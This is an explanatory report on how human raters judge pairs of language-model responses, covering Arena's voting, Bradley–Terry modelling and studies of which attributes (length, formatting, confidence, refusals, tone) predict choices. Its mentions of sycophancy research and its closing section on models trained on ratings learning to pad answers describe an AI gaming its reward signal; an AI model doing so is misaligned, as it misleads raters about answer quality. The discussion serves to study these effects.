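# Which attributes of language-model responses human raters attend to

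## How pairwise ratings are collected and modelled

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely partly on human judgement to decide what a good response looks like. They mostly gather these judgements by pairwise comparison, in which a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Raters may be paid annotators or members of the public voting on a website. They tend to pick the longer, better formatted or more confident response, but it is much less clear why. They may want such responses, or they may be choosing without having taken in every difference between the two, and a developer who trains a model on their choices would want to know which.

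### Where the comparisons come from

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, candidate responses and raters' choices among them. One of the best-known sources is Arena, a public website that started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor types in a prompt, two anonymous models each write a response, and the visitor votes for one before the site reveals the models' names. Visitors can also call a tie or mark both responses as not good enough. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes on models whose names the visitor already knows do not count towards the ranking, so brand loyalty should have little effect on it.

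AI companies also buy comparisons. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training models from human feedback, Lambert describes a typical contract as worth around $500,000. The work arrives in batches, and much of the first batches is discarded while buyer and vendor work out what they want. They also agree on detailed written instructions for the raters, which outsiders normally don't see. However, in 2022 OpenAI published the instructions for InstructGPT, one of its early chat-style models. They give pages of guidance on how to rank responses by whether they are helpful, truthful and harmless. Visitors to Arena get no such instructions, but a paid rater's choice may reflect the instructions, the rater's own taste or both. Lambert lists this among the open questions about such data.

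Rating formats also vary. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". For early versions of Claude, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so that raters had to favor one response. Other interfaces show several responses at once. Most developers then keep only which response the rater chose and which the rater rejected, so a strong preference and a very weak one look the same in the data.

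Lambert explains that raters are asked for comparisons because judging a response is far easier than writing one. People can say which of two poems is better without being able to write the better one themselves, and a poem has no answer key to check it against.

### What developers do with them

Most of the data goes into training. A reward model is a language model altered to produce a single score for a prompt and a response. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes how a developer trains the reward model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses until the chosen ones tend to score higher. The developer then trains the chatbot to write responses that score well. Anything that sways raters, including their habits and the layout of their screen, can therefore affect the score.

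Leaderboards also use comparisons, to rank whole models rather than single responses. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking with 1527 points in the week to 22 November 2026, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth. The site cautions that the ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and is not an absolute test of ability. Lambert puts Arena's annualised revenue at about $100 million within eight months of the launch of its paid testing service.

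### From random utility to Bradley–Terry

Reward models and leaderboards share the same piece of statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each response has a score, and the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their scores. (The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Zero means fifty-fifty.)

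This curve, which turns numbers into percentages, follows from random utility theory, a theory of how people choose. The theory goes back to Thurstone's work on food preferences in the 1920s, and economists developed it in the 1970s. In *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo mentions an early success in which the economist Daniel McFadden used the theory to predict demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system before it was built.

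Suppose response A is worth *a* to the rater and response B is worth *b*. At the moment of choosing, something else gets added to each: a lapse of attention, a mood, a turn of phrase that the analyst never recorded. The rater picks A if

*a* + noise on A > *b* + noise on B.

The theory needs some assumption about the noise. The usual one is that the two noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a draw below *x* is exp(−e^(−*x*)). Write *d* for *a* − *b*, and fix the noise on A at *x*. Then A wins whenever the noise on B is below *x* + *d*, which happens with probability exp(−e^(−*x*−*d*)). With *t* standing for e^(−*x*), that is exp(−*t*·e^(−*d*)). When *x* has a Gumbel distribution, *t* has the simple density e^(−*t*), so averaging over every possible value of the noise on A gives

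P(A beats B) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−*t*) · exp(−*t*·e^(−*d*)) d*t* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

The log-odds of that probability equal *d*, the difference between the two scores. For rankings of three or more responses, the same noise gives the Plackett–Luce model, in which the rater in effect picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. Normally distributed noise gives a slightly different curve, named after Thurstone.

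The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two models' scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing and a score on its own has no meaning. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that Arena multiplies the scores by 400 and adds 1000, a purely cosmetic step that makes them resemble four-digit chess ratings. On that scale, Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over Argon means it would win barely more than half of the votes between them.

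The model places all responses on a single scale, a limitation its users know well. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as it beats B, so the model cannot represent a cycle like rock–paper–scissors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as a local approximation to something more complex rather than a claim that human values are literally a single number.

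### Splitting the score into attributes

A bare score gives no hint of what earned it. To find out what raters respond to, an analyst has to break it up into attributes, which are properties on which responses differ, such as length, formatting, correctness or tone. The simplest way is a weighted sum. If Δ₁ is A's lead over B on the first attribute, Δ₂ its lead on the second, and so on, then

log-odds of choosing A = *w*₁Δ₁ + *w*₂Δ₂ + …

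Each *w* is an attribute weight, the change in the log-odds of choosing a response when that attribute increases by one unit and the other measured attributes stay fixed. The length effect is the weight on length.

Leaderboards already do a version of this. Arena's "style control" gives each model a score and adds weights for response length and for Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold type and lists. Arena found that length was the dominant style factor. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that controls for length, Markdown and loading time, the last of which is not a property of the text. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the ranking code public and shows how to run it on a public file of about 140,000 votes, so outsiders can fit such models themselves.

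In a hypothetical model, correctness has a weight of 1.5 and each extra 100 words has a weight of 0.5. If a correct answer is compared with a wrong one that is 200 words longer, the log-odds in favour of the correct answer are 1.5 − (2 × 0.5) = 0.5. By the formula, the correct answer wins 62% of the time. If the two answers were equally long, it would win 82% of the time.

A weighted sum is a compensatory rule, meaning that a gain on one attribute can make up for a loss on another. In the example, 300 extra words exactly offset an error, so a wrong answer that is more than 300 words longer than a correct one wins more than half the time.

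The example also shows how votes are used to train a reward model. Suppose the model currently gives the answers these scores. When a rater picks the correct answer, the penalty is 0.47, the negative logarithm of 0.62. When a rater picks the long wrong answer, the penalty is 0.97, and the training procedure raises that answer's score slightly to reduce the penalty. The calculation does not depend on why the rater voted that way.

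The derivation fixed the spread of the noise, but raters can be more or less erratic, and more noise lowers the scale, the factor that multiplies all the weights. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, shows that only the product of scale and weight can be estimated from choices. The probability that a rater picks the higher-scoring response falls towards 50% as the scale approaches zero and rises towards 100% as the scale grows. Doubling the scale in the example raises the weights to 3 and 1 and the log-odds to 1, so the correct answer wins 73% of the time, but an error still affects the score as much as 300 words do. Choice Modelling Academy's *The multinomial logit model* (2025) therefore warns against comparing weights across studies, since a smaller length effect in one dataset may only mean that its raters were less consistent overall. The ratio of two weights is safer to compare,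 provided the scale affects both alike.

### How a choice survey differs

Much of the theory about which attributes people attend to comes from choice surveys, which researchers in transport, marketing and energy use to measure what trade-offs people will make. Choice Modelling Academy's *Decision rules* (2025) uses the standard example of two train services that differ only in two numbers. A survey might list each train's journey time and fare in a table and ask the respondent to pick one.

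The researcher who writes the table chooses the attributes and their values. Even if fast trains are usually expensive, the survey can include a fast, cheap train and a slow, expensive one, so that time and fare vary separately and the analyst can estimate the weight of each. The respondent can take in the whole table at a glance.

Raters have to work out the attributes of a language model's response for themselves. They can see its length at once, but to tell whether it is correct they have to read it, and often have to know the subject or look things up. Similarly, an analyst can count words with a program, but somebody has to establish whether each answer is right. Nobody varies the attributes independently, so longer answers may also be more detailed and more carefully organised. If the analyst has no measure of detail, the weight on length will include some of the effect of detail. The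 same problem arises with tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* describes its analysis as observational and acknowledges that positive-sounding answers may simply be better.

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from real decisions such as purchases, from stated preferences, which they collect under experimental conditions. A paid rater's comparisons are close to stated preferences, like answers to a survey. Votes from people who bring genuine questions to Arena are closer to revealed preferences, although a vote commits them to nothing.

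### Noticing, being swayed and valuing

A positive weight on length means that longer responses win more often when the other measured attributes are equal. It does not imply that raters noticed the length or that they like long answers.

A rater notices an attribute when they perceive it, for example by seeing that one answer is a screen longer or by reading the sentence with the wrong date in it. An attribute sways a rater if changing it would change how likely they are to choose the response. A rater values an attribute if, fully informed and with time to think, they would still count it as a reason for choosing. In practice, any of these can occur without the others. A rater can notice a row of emoji and not care, or find a long answer thorough without registering its length. A rater who cares a great deal about correctness will show no sign of it in a comparison where they missed the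 error.

Estimated weights measure only how much attributes sway raters, and only if the analyst has measured the right attributes. They don't show whether an effect is a bias, which also depends on whether raters would endorse it. A length effect, for example, is a bias only if a fully informed rater would not endorse it.

Economists have long worried about the gap between what people choose and what they value. Lambert cites Amartya Sen's 1973 argument that choice and preference differ, and Albert Hirschman's 1984 argument that people have preferences about their own preferences. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this concern to current training practice. They consider a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts. Under random utility theory, this indicates a mild preference for A, which they accept is often the right reading. But the theory does not distinguish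 this rater from one who has no preference and answers only because the task requires it, or from one whose choices depend on surface wording or the order of presentation.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency was systematic in two datasets of human feedback. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect, but judging harm is probably harder than picking the better of two answers to a factual question. Inconsistent raters may also hold different views from the rest, so the reversal does not prove that their answers were meaningless. Ghafouri and colleagues think the ordinary reading of ratings is plausible where one response is clearly better.

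### Four explanations

In the invented example the longer, wrong answer still wins 38% of the time. There are four broad accounts of why real raters might choose that way, the last three of them from research on choice surveys:

- Raters weigh everything, the error included, and the extra length or structure is worth something to them.
- Raters ignore some attributes, so that a rater may choose as if correctness had no influence at all (attribute non-attendance).
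- Raters decide on the attribute that matters most to them and stop there, turning to the next only if there is a tie (a lexicographic rule).
- Raters choose differently when a comparison is hard, because there is a lot of text, say, or because the attributes conflict (choice complexity).

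## Which attributes of responses predict raters' choices

Early work tested attributes that researchers already suspected of influencing raters. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that much of the gain from training on human feedback came with longer responses, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of that gain. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a persuasive response that agreed with them to a correct one.

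Studies like these can only find attributes that researchers thought to test. For *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues used a program to identify attributes first, then checked which ones correlated with a response being preferred. They applied the method to seven preference datasets, so raters in very different settings can be compared.

### Finding attributes without naming them first

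The method starts with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Subtracting one response's list from the other's describes how the two differ, but people can't interpret the resulting numbers. Movva and colleagues therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few building blocks. It has 32 blocks for each dataset and uses about four of them per pair. Each block is a candidate attribute, and its value is positive if response A has more of that attribute and negative if B does.

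In the second step, a language model names each attribute by reading five pairs with large values on it and writing a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model then decides which response in each of 300 new pairs fits the description better. Movva and colleagues drop the description if these decisions don't correlate with the attribute's values. They keep about 20 of the 32 in a typical dataset.

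The third step is a regression much like the weighted sum used to split up a response's score:

log-odds of choosing A = *α* + *β* × (A's lead on the attribute) + *γ* × (A's lead in word count).

This analysis tests one attribute at a time and controls only for length, so two attributes could both appear to predict the same choices. However, when Movva and colleagues put the ten strongest attributes from each of five datasets into one regression per dataset, 47 of the 50 still predicted choice.

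Each reported effect is the change in response A's win rate from pairs in which B has more of the attribute to pairs in which A does. Because the labels A and B are random, an effect of +19 points means that the response with more of the attribute wins about 59.5% of the time at equal length and loses 40.5%. This corresponds to an attribute weight of about 0.4 in log-odds.

The first two steps alone show which attributes vary across a dataset's responses. Movva and colleagues call these attributes "measurable preferences", and they call the ones that predict raters' choices "expressed preferences". Two of their datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave raters the same instruction, to start a conversation about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the topic. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses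 with deliberately different values, so they differ more in content, such as whether they mention social justice. Raters may care a great deal about an attribute that is missing from a dataset's results but never have had the chance to choose based on it.

### What wins at equal length

The table gives some of the larger effects that Movva and colleagues found, and some smaller ones from Reddit. HH-RLHF is an early Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless behaviour. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the two responses differ on the attribute.

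| Dataset | Attribute of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasis on sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
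| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Raters most consistently prefer direct answers and structured formatting. The formatting effect is largest in Community Alignment, where a response in prose beats one with lists about 26% of the time, although raters there disagree about lists more than about anything else. PRISM is a partial exception, with a small preference of 5 points for answers without lists.

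Whether raters favor refusals depends on the dataset. On LMArena, a response that refuses wins only about a third of the time. Movva and colleagues looked at these pairs and found that the refusing model had usually turned down a toxic request that the other model went along with. In HH-RLHF, the response that goes along with a violent or illegal request tends to lose. The effect is larger in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built around safety, where the penalty for fulfilling a harmful request is 34 points. It is hard to tell whether the raters themselves differ or only their task does. Someone who types a toxic request into a public website presumably wants it fulfilled, whereas a paid rater may be working from instructions about harm.

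Refusals also affect leaderboard rankings. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal attribute was strongest, then recalculated the ranking. The scores of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

Raters mostly prefer confident responses. Hedging counts against a response by 21 points on LMArena and 14 in HH-RLHF, and definitive answers do well on Reddit. But PRISM's raters, who often discussed abortion or religion, marked down responses that asserted definitive opinions (−8) as well as those that declined to give any. They seem to have wanted a model that engages with a contested question and stays balanced.

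To compare five datasets, Movva and colleagues also had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each for the same twelve attributes. Flippant jokes raise a response's win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone raises the win rate on LMArena but has the largest negative effect of the twelve attributes in PRISM. Taking a critical stance that emphasises harms raises the win rate on Reddit and lowers it in Community Alignment. Movva and colleagues treat this stance as the opposite of sycophancy. If so, whether raters reward agreeableness depends on the setting. But the attribute measures sycophancy only loosely, because a response can criticise a product or a plan without contradicting the user.

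The Reddit data also differ from the rest because the responses are comments written by people and the choices are upvotes. The preference for jokes among Reddit users may therefore not carry over to people who rate language models.

Movva and colleagues tested how well these attributes predict raters' choices by comparing them with an ordinary reward model trained on each dataset. They scored predictions by AUC, the probability of ranking a random pair that response A won above a random pair that response B won. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Averaged over five datasets, the named attributes achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 93% on LMArena (an AUC of 0.700 against the reward model's 0.716) but only 30% on HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789).

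LMArena's votes are hard to predict by any method, so a good part of them must reflect disagreement between voters, noise, or something in the responses that a small reward model cannot detect. HH-RLHF's choices are more predictable, but not from a short list of attributes. Movva and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may come from qualities that depend on the prompt, such as whether the response is correct.

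### Length, layout and tone on Arena

Arena's own analysis covers fewer attributes but deals with a problem that Movva and colleagues leave open. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced style control in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) opens with two puzzles: why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high, and why Claude ranked so low when many people's experience suggested otherwise. Written out, the regression is:

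log-odds that A wins = (score of A's model − score of B's model) + *w* × (*L*_A − *L*_B) / (*L*_A + *L*_B) + …

Here *L* is length in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. The dots stand for similar terms for headings, bold type and lists. Arena divides the difference in length by the two answers' combined length because 20 extra tokens matter more in a short answer. The length term is about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

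With style held fixed, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, and on hard prompts it tied for first place.

Markdown had a much smaller weight than length in this regression, which is hard to reconcile with the +19 points that Movva and colleagues found for formatting at equal length. The model scores may explain much of the difference. If a model formats heavily and also answers well, Arena's regression includes the effect of the good answers in that model's score. The weights on style then come from how the model's formatting and length vary from one response to the next. Movva and colleagues have no such scores, so if stronger models also use more headings and lists, their estimate for formatting will include some of the effect of model strength. They also removed maths and coding questions, which Arena kept.

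Arena later added the number of emoji and the tone of the response to its regression. A language model sorted tone into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Positive tone kept its advantage when Arena removed the formatting attributes from the regression. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena suspects this is because some users ask the chatbot to "roast" them and vote for it when it does. As with refusals and jokes, the effect of tone depends on what the user asked for.

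Users also respond to citations. In *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan and colleagues collected about 12,000 votes on models that search the web before they answer. The number of citations influenced users' votes even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. Users can see at a glance how many citations a response has, but they have to open and read the cited pages to check them. Treating citations as a sign of quality without checking them is not necessarily careless if responses with more citations are usually better researched.

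### How often the longer response wins

A simpler way to look at length is to count how often the longer response wins, with nothing else held fixed. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected 2,205 comparisons in seven languages from a team of 15 annotators. The annotators judged which response was better overall and also which was more relevant, natural, truthful and safe. For overall quality, and with an adjustment for ties, they preferred the longer response in these shares of comparisons:

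| Language | Longer response preferred |
|---|---|
| Norwegian | 58% |
| Spanish | 58% |
| English | 61% |
| Yoruba | 64% |
| Urdu | 69% |
| French | 78% |
| Hindi | 87% |

It would be a mistake to rank cultures by these figures, because only one annotator labelled each pair and each language other than English has just 86 to 200 pairs, so one person's taste could change a figure a lot. Mikhailov and colleagues also used different response models for English, and they warn against attributing the differences to language alone.

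A preference for longer responses does not seem to require haste. These annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair, checked facts when they needed to, and wrote a reason for every judgement, yet they still favoured the longer response in all seven languages.

Content probably explains some of that preference. Averaged over the languages, the annotators judged the longer response more relevant 65% of the time, meaning that it better fulfilled the user's request. The figure was 57% for truthfulness and 51% for safety, though many ties pull both towards 50%. The length effect is not a bias to the extent that a longer response answers more of the question.

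In HH-RLHF, length hardly distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, report an average of 956 characters for chosen responses and 940 for rejected ones, a gap of about three words. However, their examples show whole dialogues in both the chosen and rejected columns, with identical earlier turns. If the averages also include those turns, the 16-character gap is still correct, but it is a larger fraction of the final response than the totals suggest.

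An average over all prompts can also hide effects that cancel out. Suppose raters prefer detailed answers when a question is ordinary and short refusals when it is harmful. Chosen and rejected responses could then have the same average length, even though length predicts choice within each kind of prompt. The effects of refusing may cancel out in the same way. Oprea and Bâra find nearly the same refusal rate among chosen and rejected responses, 72–73%, and conclude that refusal is not a strong factor. But in the same dataset, Movva and colleagues found a clear penalty for responses that go along with violent or illegal requests. The refusal rate looks too high to include only real refusals, so the indicator probably counts other text too.

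Oprea and Bâra's own reward models suggest that combinations of attributes help predict raters' choices. Length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt each differ little between chosen and rejected responses, but adding all four raised the AUC of their best model from 0.74 to 0.84.

### When raters also judge accuracy

Most of these datasets don't measure whether a response is correct, but a medical one partly does. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who also rated responses for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities on a scale from −2 to +2. In 5,168 pairs, both responses had enough ratings to test what predicted the choice.

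They fitted separate regressions for three groups of attributes and compared them by McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than a coin flip and 1 for perfect prediction:

| Attributes | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusal and referral to a professional | 0.0002 |
| All of them together | 0.731 |

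Elhassan and colleagues call the second group "surface" attributes and conclude that they explain slightly more of clinicians' preferences than safety does. That label is hard to defend, because clarity and completeness are clinicians' own ratings, and a medical answer that omits a warning sign is incomplete in a way that can hurt somebody. Most of what one group predicts, the other predicts too, since their separate figures add up to more than 1 but all the attributes together reach only 0.731. Adding the surface attributes to the safety ratings improves the fit by about 0.18, compared with about 0.14 for the reverse.

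Clinicians chose the response they had rated less accurate in only 2.1% of pairs. They chose the one they had rated more accurate in 61%, and rated both equally accurate in the other 37%. When they rated one response more accurate, they therefore chose it about 97% of the time. For harmlessness, they chose the worse-rated response in 4.0% of pairs and gave equal ratings in 42%. These results show little sign that clinicians knowingly traded accuracy for style. Length and clarity could influence choices most when clinicians rated both responses equally accurate.

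Two things weaken this evidence. The same clinician rated the responses and chose among them, so clinicians may have scored a response they liked as more accurate than it was. Asking people to rate accuracy also makes them think about it, and Arena doesn't prompt its visitors to do that.

The winning responses in this study were also longer than the losing ones, but clinicians gave a failing accuracy score to about 50% of the longer responses and 24% of the shorter ones. This gap may exist because difficult cases lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, and the models did not all face the same cases. The responses contained so few refusals that the data could hardly have revealed whether refusals affected raters' choices.

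### What such regressions cannot show

None of these regressions establishes what causes a rater to choose one response over another, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge. In their analysis of Community Alignment, for example, emphasising sustainability is associated with a 34-point drop. Raters were probably punishing responses that strayed from the question rather than showing hostility to environmental concerns, since 75% of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and got advice about renting and thrift shopping. Another asked how to build a website and got information about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. A reward model trained on these choices could nevertheless learn to mark down sustainability even for users who ask about it.

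The same thing can happen to length. Take the earlier hypothetical model, in which correctness has a weight of 1.5, but suppose now that raters don't care about length at all. Suppose too that each extra 100 words brings an average lead of 0.2 in correctness, because longer answers are more often right. If the analyst records only length, then approximately

estimated weight on length = true weight on length + (weight on correctness × lead in correctness per unit of length)

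= 0 + (1.5 × 0.2) = 0.3 per 100 words.

If longer answers contained fewer mistakes, an analyst who left out correctness would wrongly attribute some of its effect to length. If longer answers contained more mistakes, the bias would run the other way and could hide a real preference for length. Leaving out correctness also adds noise, which somewhat lowers the scale of the estimated coefficients.

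Controlling for length can hide real differences in quality. Arena gives the example of a reasoning question where writing out the steps makes the model's answer both longer and better. A regression that attributes the effect of the extra length to style therefore underrates the model. Arena said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effects of style and quality.

Factors outside the text of the responses can also influence votes. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, describe a French government website that works like Arena and has gathered more than 250,000 votes. They warn that users may judge a slow model less favorably regardless of what it writes, and that some may not read both responses carefully. The site does not record which responses each user read.

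Correctness is the most important gap. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, because correctness might dominate the choices there and their embeddings are unlikely to capture it. Their effects describe advice, opinion and creative writing, and can't be used to estimate how much formatting would make up for a factual error. Arena's style control doesn't measure correctness either. Mikhailov and colleagues did ask about truthfulness, and their annotators called it a tie in 72% of comparisons. The two responses may have been equally true in some of those ties, and the annotator may have missed an error in others. Distinguishing these cases would require independently checking the facts in each response.

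## The view that raters weigh everything and want longer, more structured answers

The simplest explanation of these patterns is that raters read both responses, weigh the differences and pick the one they want. On this view, raters who choose a long answer with headings and lists have not overlooked anything. They follow a compensatory rule, in which strengths can offset weaknesses, and give length and structure positive weight because they have reasons to want them.

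Raters may prefer longer, more structured answers because they value detail and clear layout in themselves. Or they may care about something that is hard to check, such as correctness, and treat length as a sign of it. Both are sensible ways to choose. Experts who can check an answer should still value detail, but they shouldn't need length as a sign of correctness.

### A taste for detail and structure

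Longer answers have room to cover more of what a user might need. Some evidence for this comes from models trained without human comparisons. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which Mahmoud and colleagues rewarded models for meeting a rubric, a checklist of what a good response should contain and avoid. Criteria for what to include carried 90.2% of the weight, and responses that met more of them tended to be longer than other responses to the same prompt. Meeting the criteria for what to leave out was not linked to length. Responses can therefore grow longer even if no rater prefers length for its own sake, because the rubric gives more weight to including content than to omitting it.

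Structure can also make an answer easier to use. In Community Alignment, one of the datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed, a rater who had asked about a bike tour chose the response with a numbered list of stops, explaining that the list made the route easier to read and understand. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that some users explicitly ask for a long and detailed answer. The paper proposes a way to remove length effects from reward models but leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length.

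The length effect persists when raters hear responses instead of reading them. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 46 people rated responses played as audio, which has no visible layout and is hard to skim. Longer responses still got higher ratings, with an estimated effect of 3.5 points that fell only to 3.3 after adjusting for how good the audio sounded.

### How much raters differ

If these effects come from taste, raters should disagree about them, and each rater should be fairly consistent. Movva and colleagues could look for this in Community Alignment because it records who made each choice. They used a form of mixed logit, a choice model in which attribute weights vary continuously from person to person:

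log-odds that rater *r* chooses A = *α* + *β*ᵣ × (A's lead on the attribute) + *γ* × (A's lead in word count).

Each rater's weight *β*ᵣ comes from a normal distribution with mean *β* and standard deviation *τ*. The larger *τ* is, the more raters disagree. Movva and colleagues estimated *τ* by running a separate regression for each rater and pooling the results. The weights below are for a response that leads the other by one standard deviation on the attribute.

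| Attribute of the response | Average weight (*β*) | Spread across raters (*τ*) |
|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 |
| Direct, practical suggestions | +0.39 | 0.22 |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 |
| Emphasis on outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 |

Raters disagree about lists far more than about anything else. All else equal, the average rater picks the more prose-like response 41% of the time. A rater who likes lists one standard deviation more than average picks it 31% of the time, and one who likes them one standard deviation less picks it 51%. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters prefer paragraphs. By the same calculation, only about 4% would be against direct, practical suggestions.

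The weight on prose also varied with raters' age, education and gender. When Movva and colleagues estimated a rater's own weight on prose from up to 16 conversations, they predicted that rater's other choices slightly better, raising AUC by up to 1.1%, a gain that random noise wouldn't have produced. The 18% figure is less certain, because it assumes that raters' weights follow a normal curve, and some of those raters might simply ignore layout.

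Disagreement about length turns up when several people judge the same pair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several raters per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Leaving out cases where raters had at most slight preferences, they found that raters disagreed about the better response in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Three of the researchers then read 50 such pairs from each dataset and labelled the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair:

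| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual taste or an unclear request influenced more than 75% of the disagreements between raters, and that it is a mistake to treat dissent as noise. In one pair of responses, to a user who asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one had 356 words and the other 53, and sensible people could choose either. Raters may also read an underspecified prompt in different ways. When a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response described the server and the other produced a command prompt.

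I would expect this to be roughly right.

However, the researchers inferred these causes by reading each pair, without asking the raters. If one rater missed an error in the longer response and another caught it, the researchers could easily have classified the pair under "amount of detail". Zhang and colleagues note that errors can be hard to detect.

### Length as a sign of quality

A rater with no taste for long answers may still have good reason to choose them. Suppose that exactly one of two answers is right and the rater can't tell which. From experience, the rater knows that 60% of right answers are long, against 40% of wrong ones. Response A is long and B is short. If the lengths are independent and the two answers start with equal chances, Bayes' rule gives

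P(A is right) = (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 69%.

The numerator is the chance that a right answer is long and a wrong one short, and the denominator adds the chance of the reverse. The odds are 2.25 to 1 that the longer answer is right. A rater who only wants correct answers should therefore choose it, and an analyst who can't observe correctness will find a positive weight on length.

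The rater may also learn something from reading, and the better they can check the answers, the less length should sway them. Suppose the text gives the impression that the shorter answer is right. If the rater's impressions are right 60% of the time, this one favors the shorter answer by 1.5 to 1, but the longer answer is still ahead overall by 1.5 to 1 because of its length. If the rater is an expert whose impressions are right 90% of the time, the impression favors the shorter answer by 9 to 1, which puts it ahead overall by 4 to 1.

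*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people used length in roughly this way. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most had no expertise in the subjects of the harder questions. Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations' length and expressed uncertainty, and participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations.

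A preference for detail can't easily explain this, because participants were judging whether the answer was right, not whether they liked it. Length was also no evidence of accuracy here, because the model had picked its answer before it wrote the explanation, and a longer explanation couldn't make that answer more accurate. Participants may have trusted longer explanations out of a habit that works elsewhere, or the longer explanations may have contained more persuasive reasons.

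### When models learn to write at length

The habit works only while length and quality are correlated among the answers that raters see. Training on raters' choices can break that correlation, because a model can usually add words more easily than it can make an answer correct. The table applies the same formula to three hypothetical situations.

| | Right answers that are long | Wrong answers that are long | Chance that the longer answer is right |
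|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 60% | 40% | 69% |
| All answers are padded | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Mainly wrong answers are padded | 60% | 80% | 27% |

In the last case, a rater who still judges by length expects to be right 69% of the time but picks the wrong answer 73% of the time. The rater's reasoning is the same as before, but it relies on outdated percentages.

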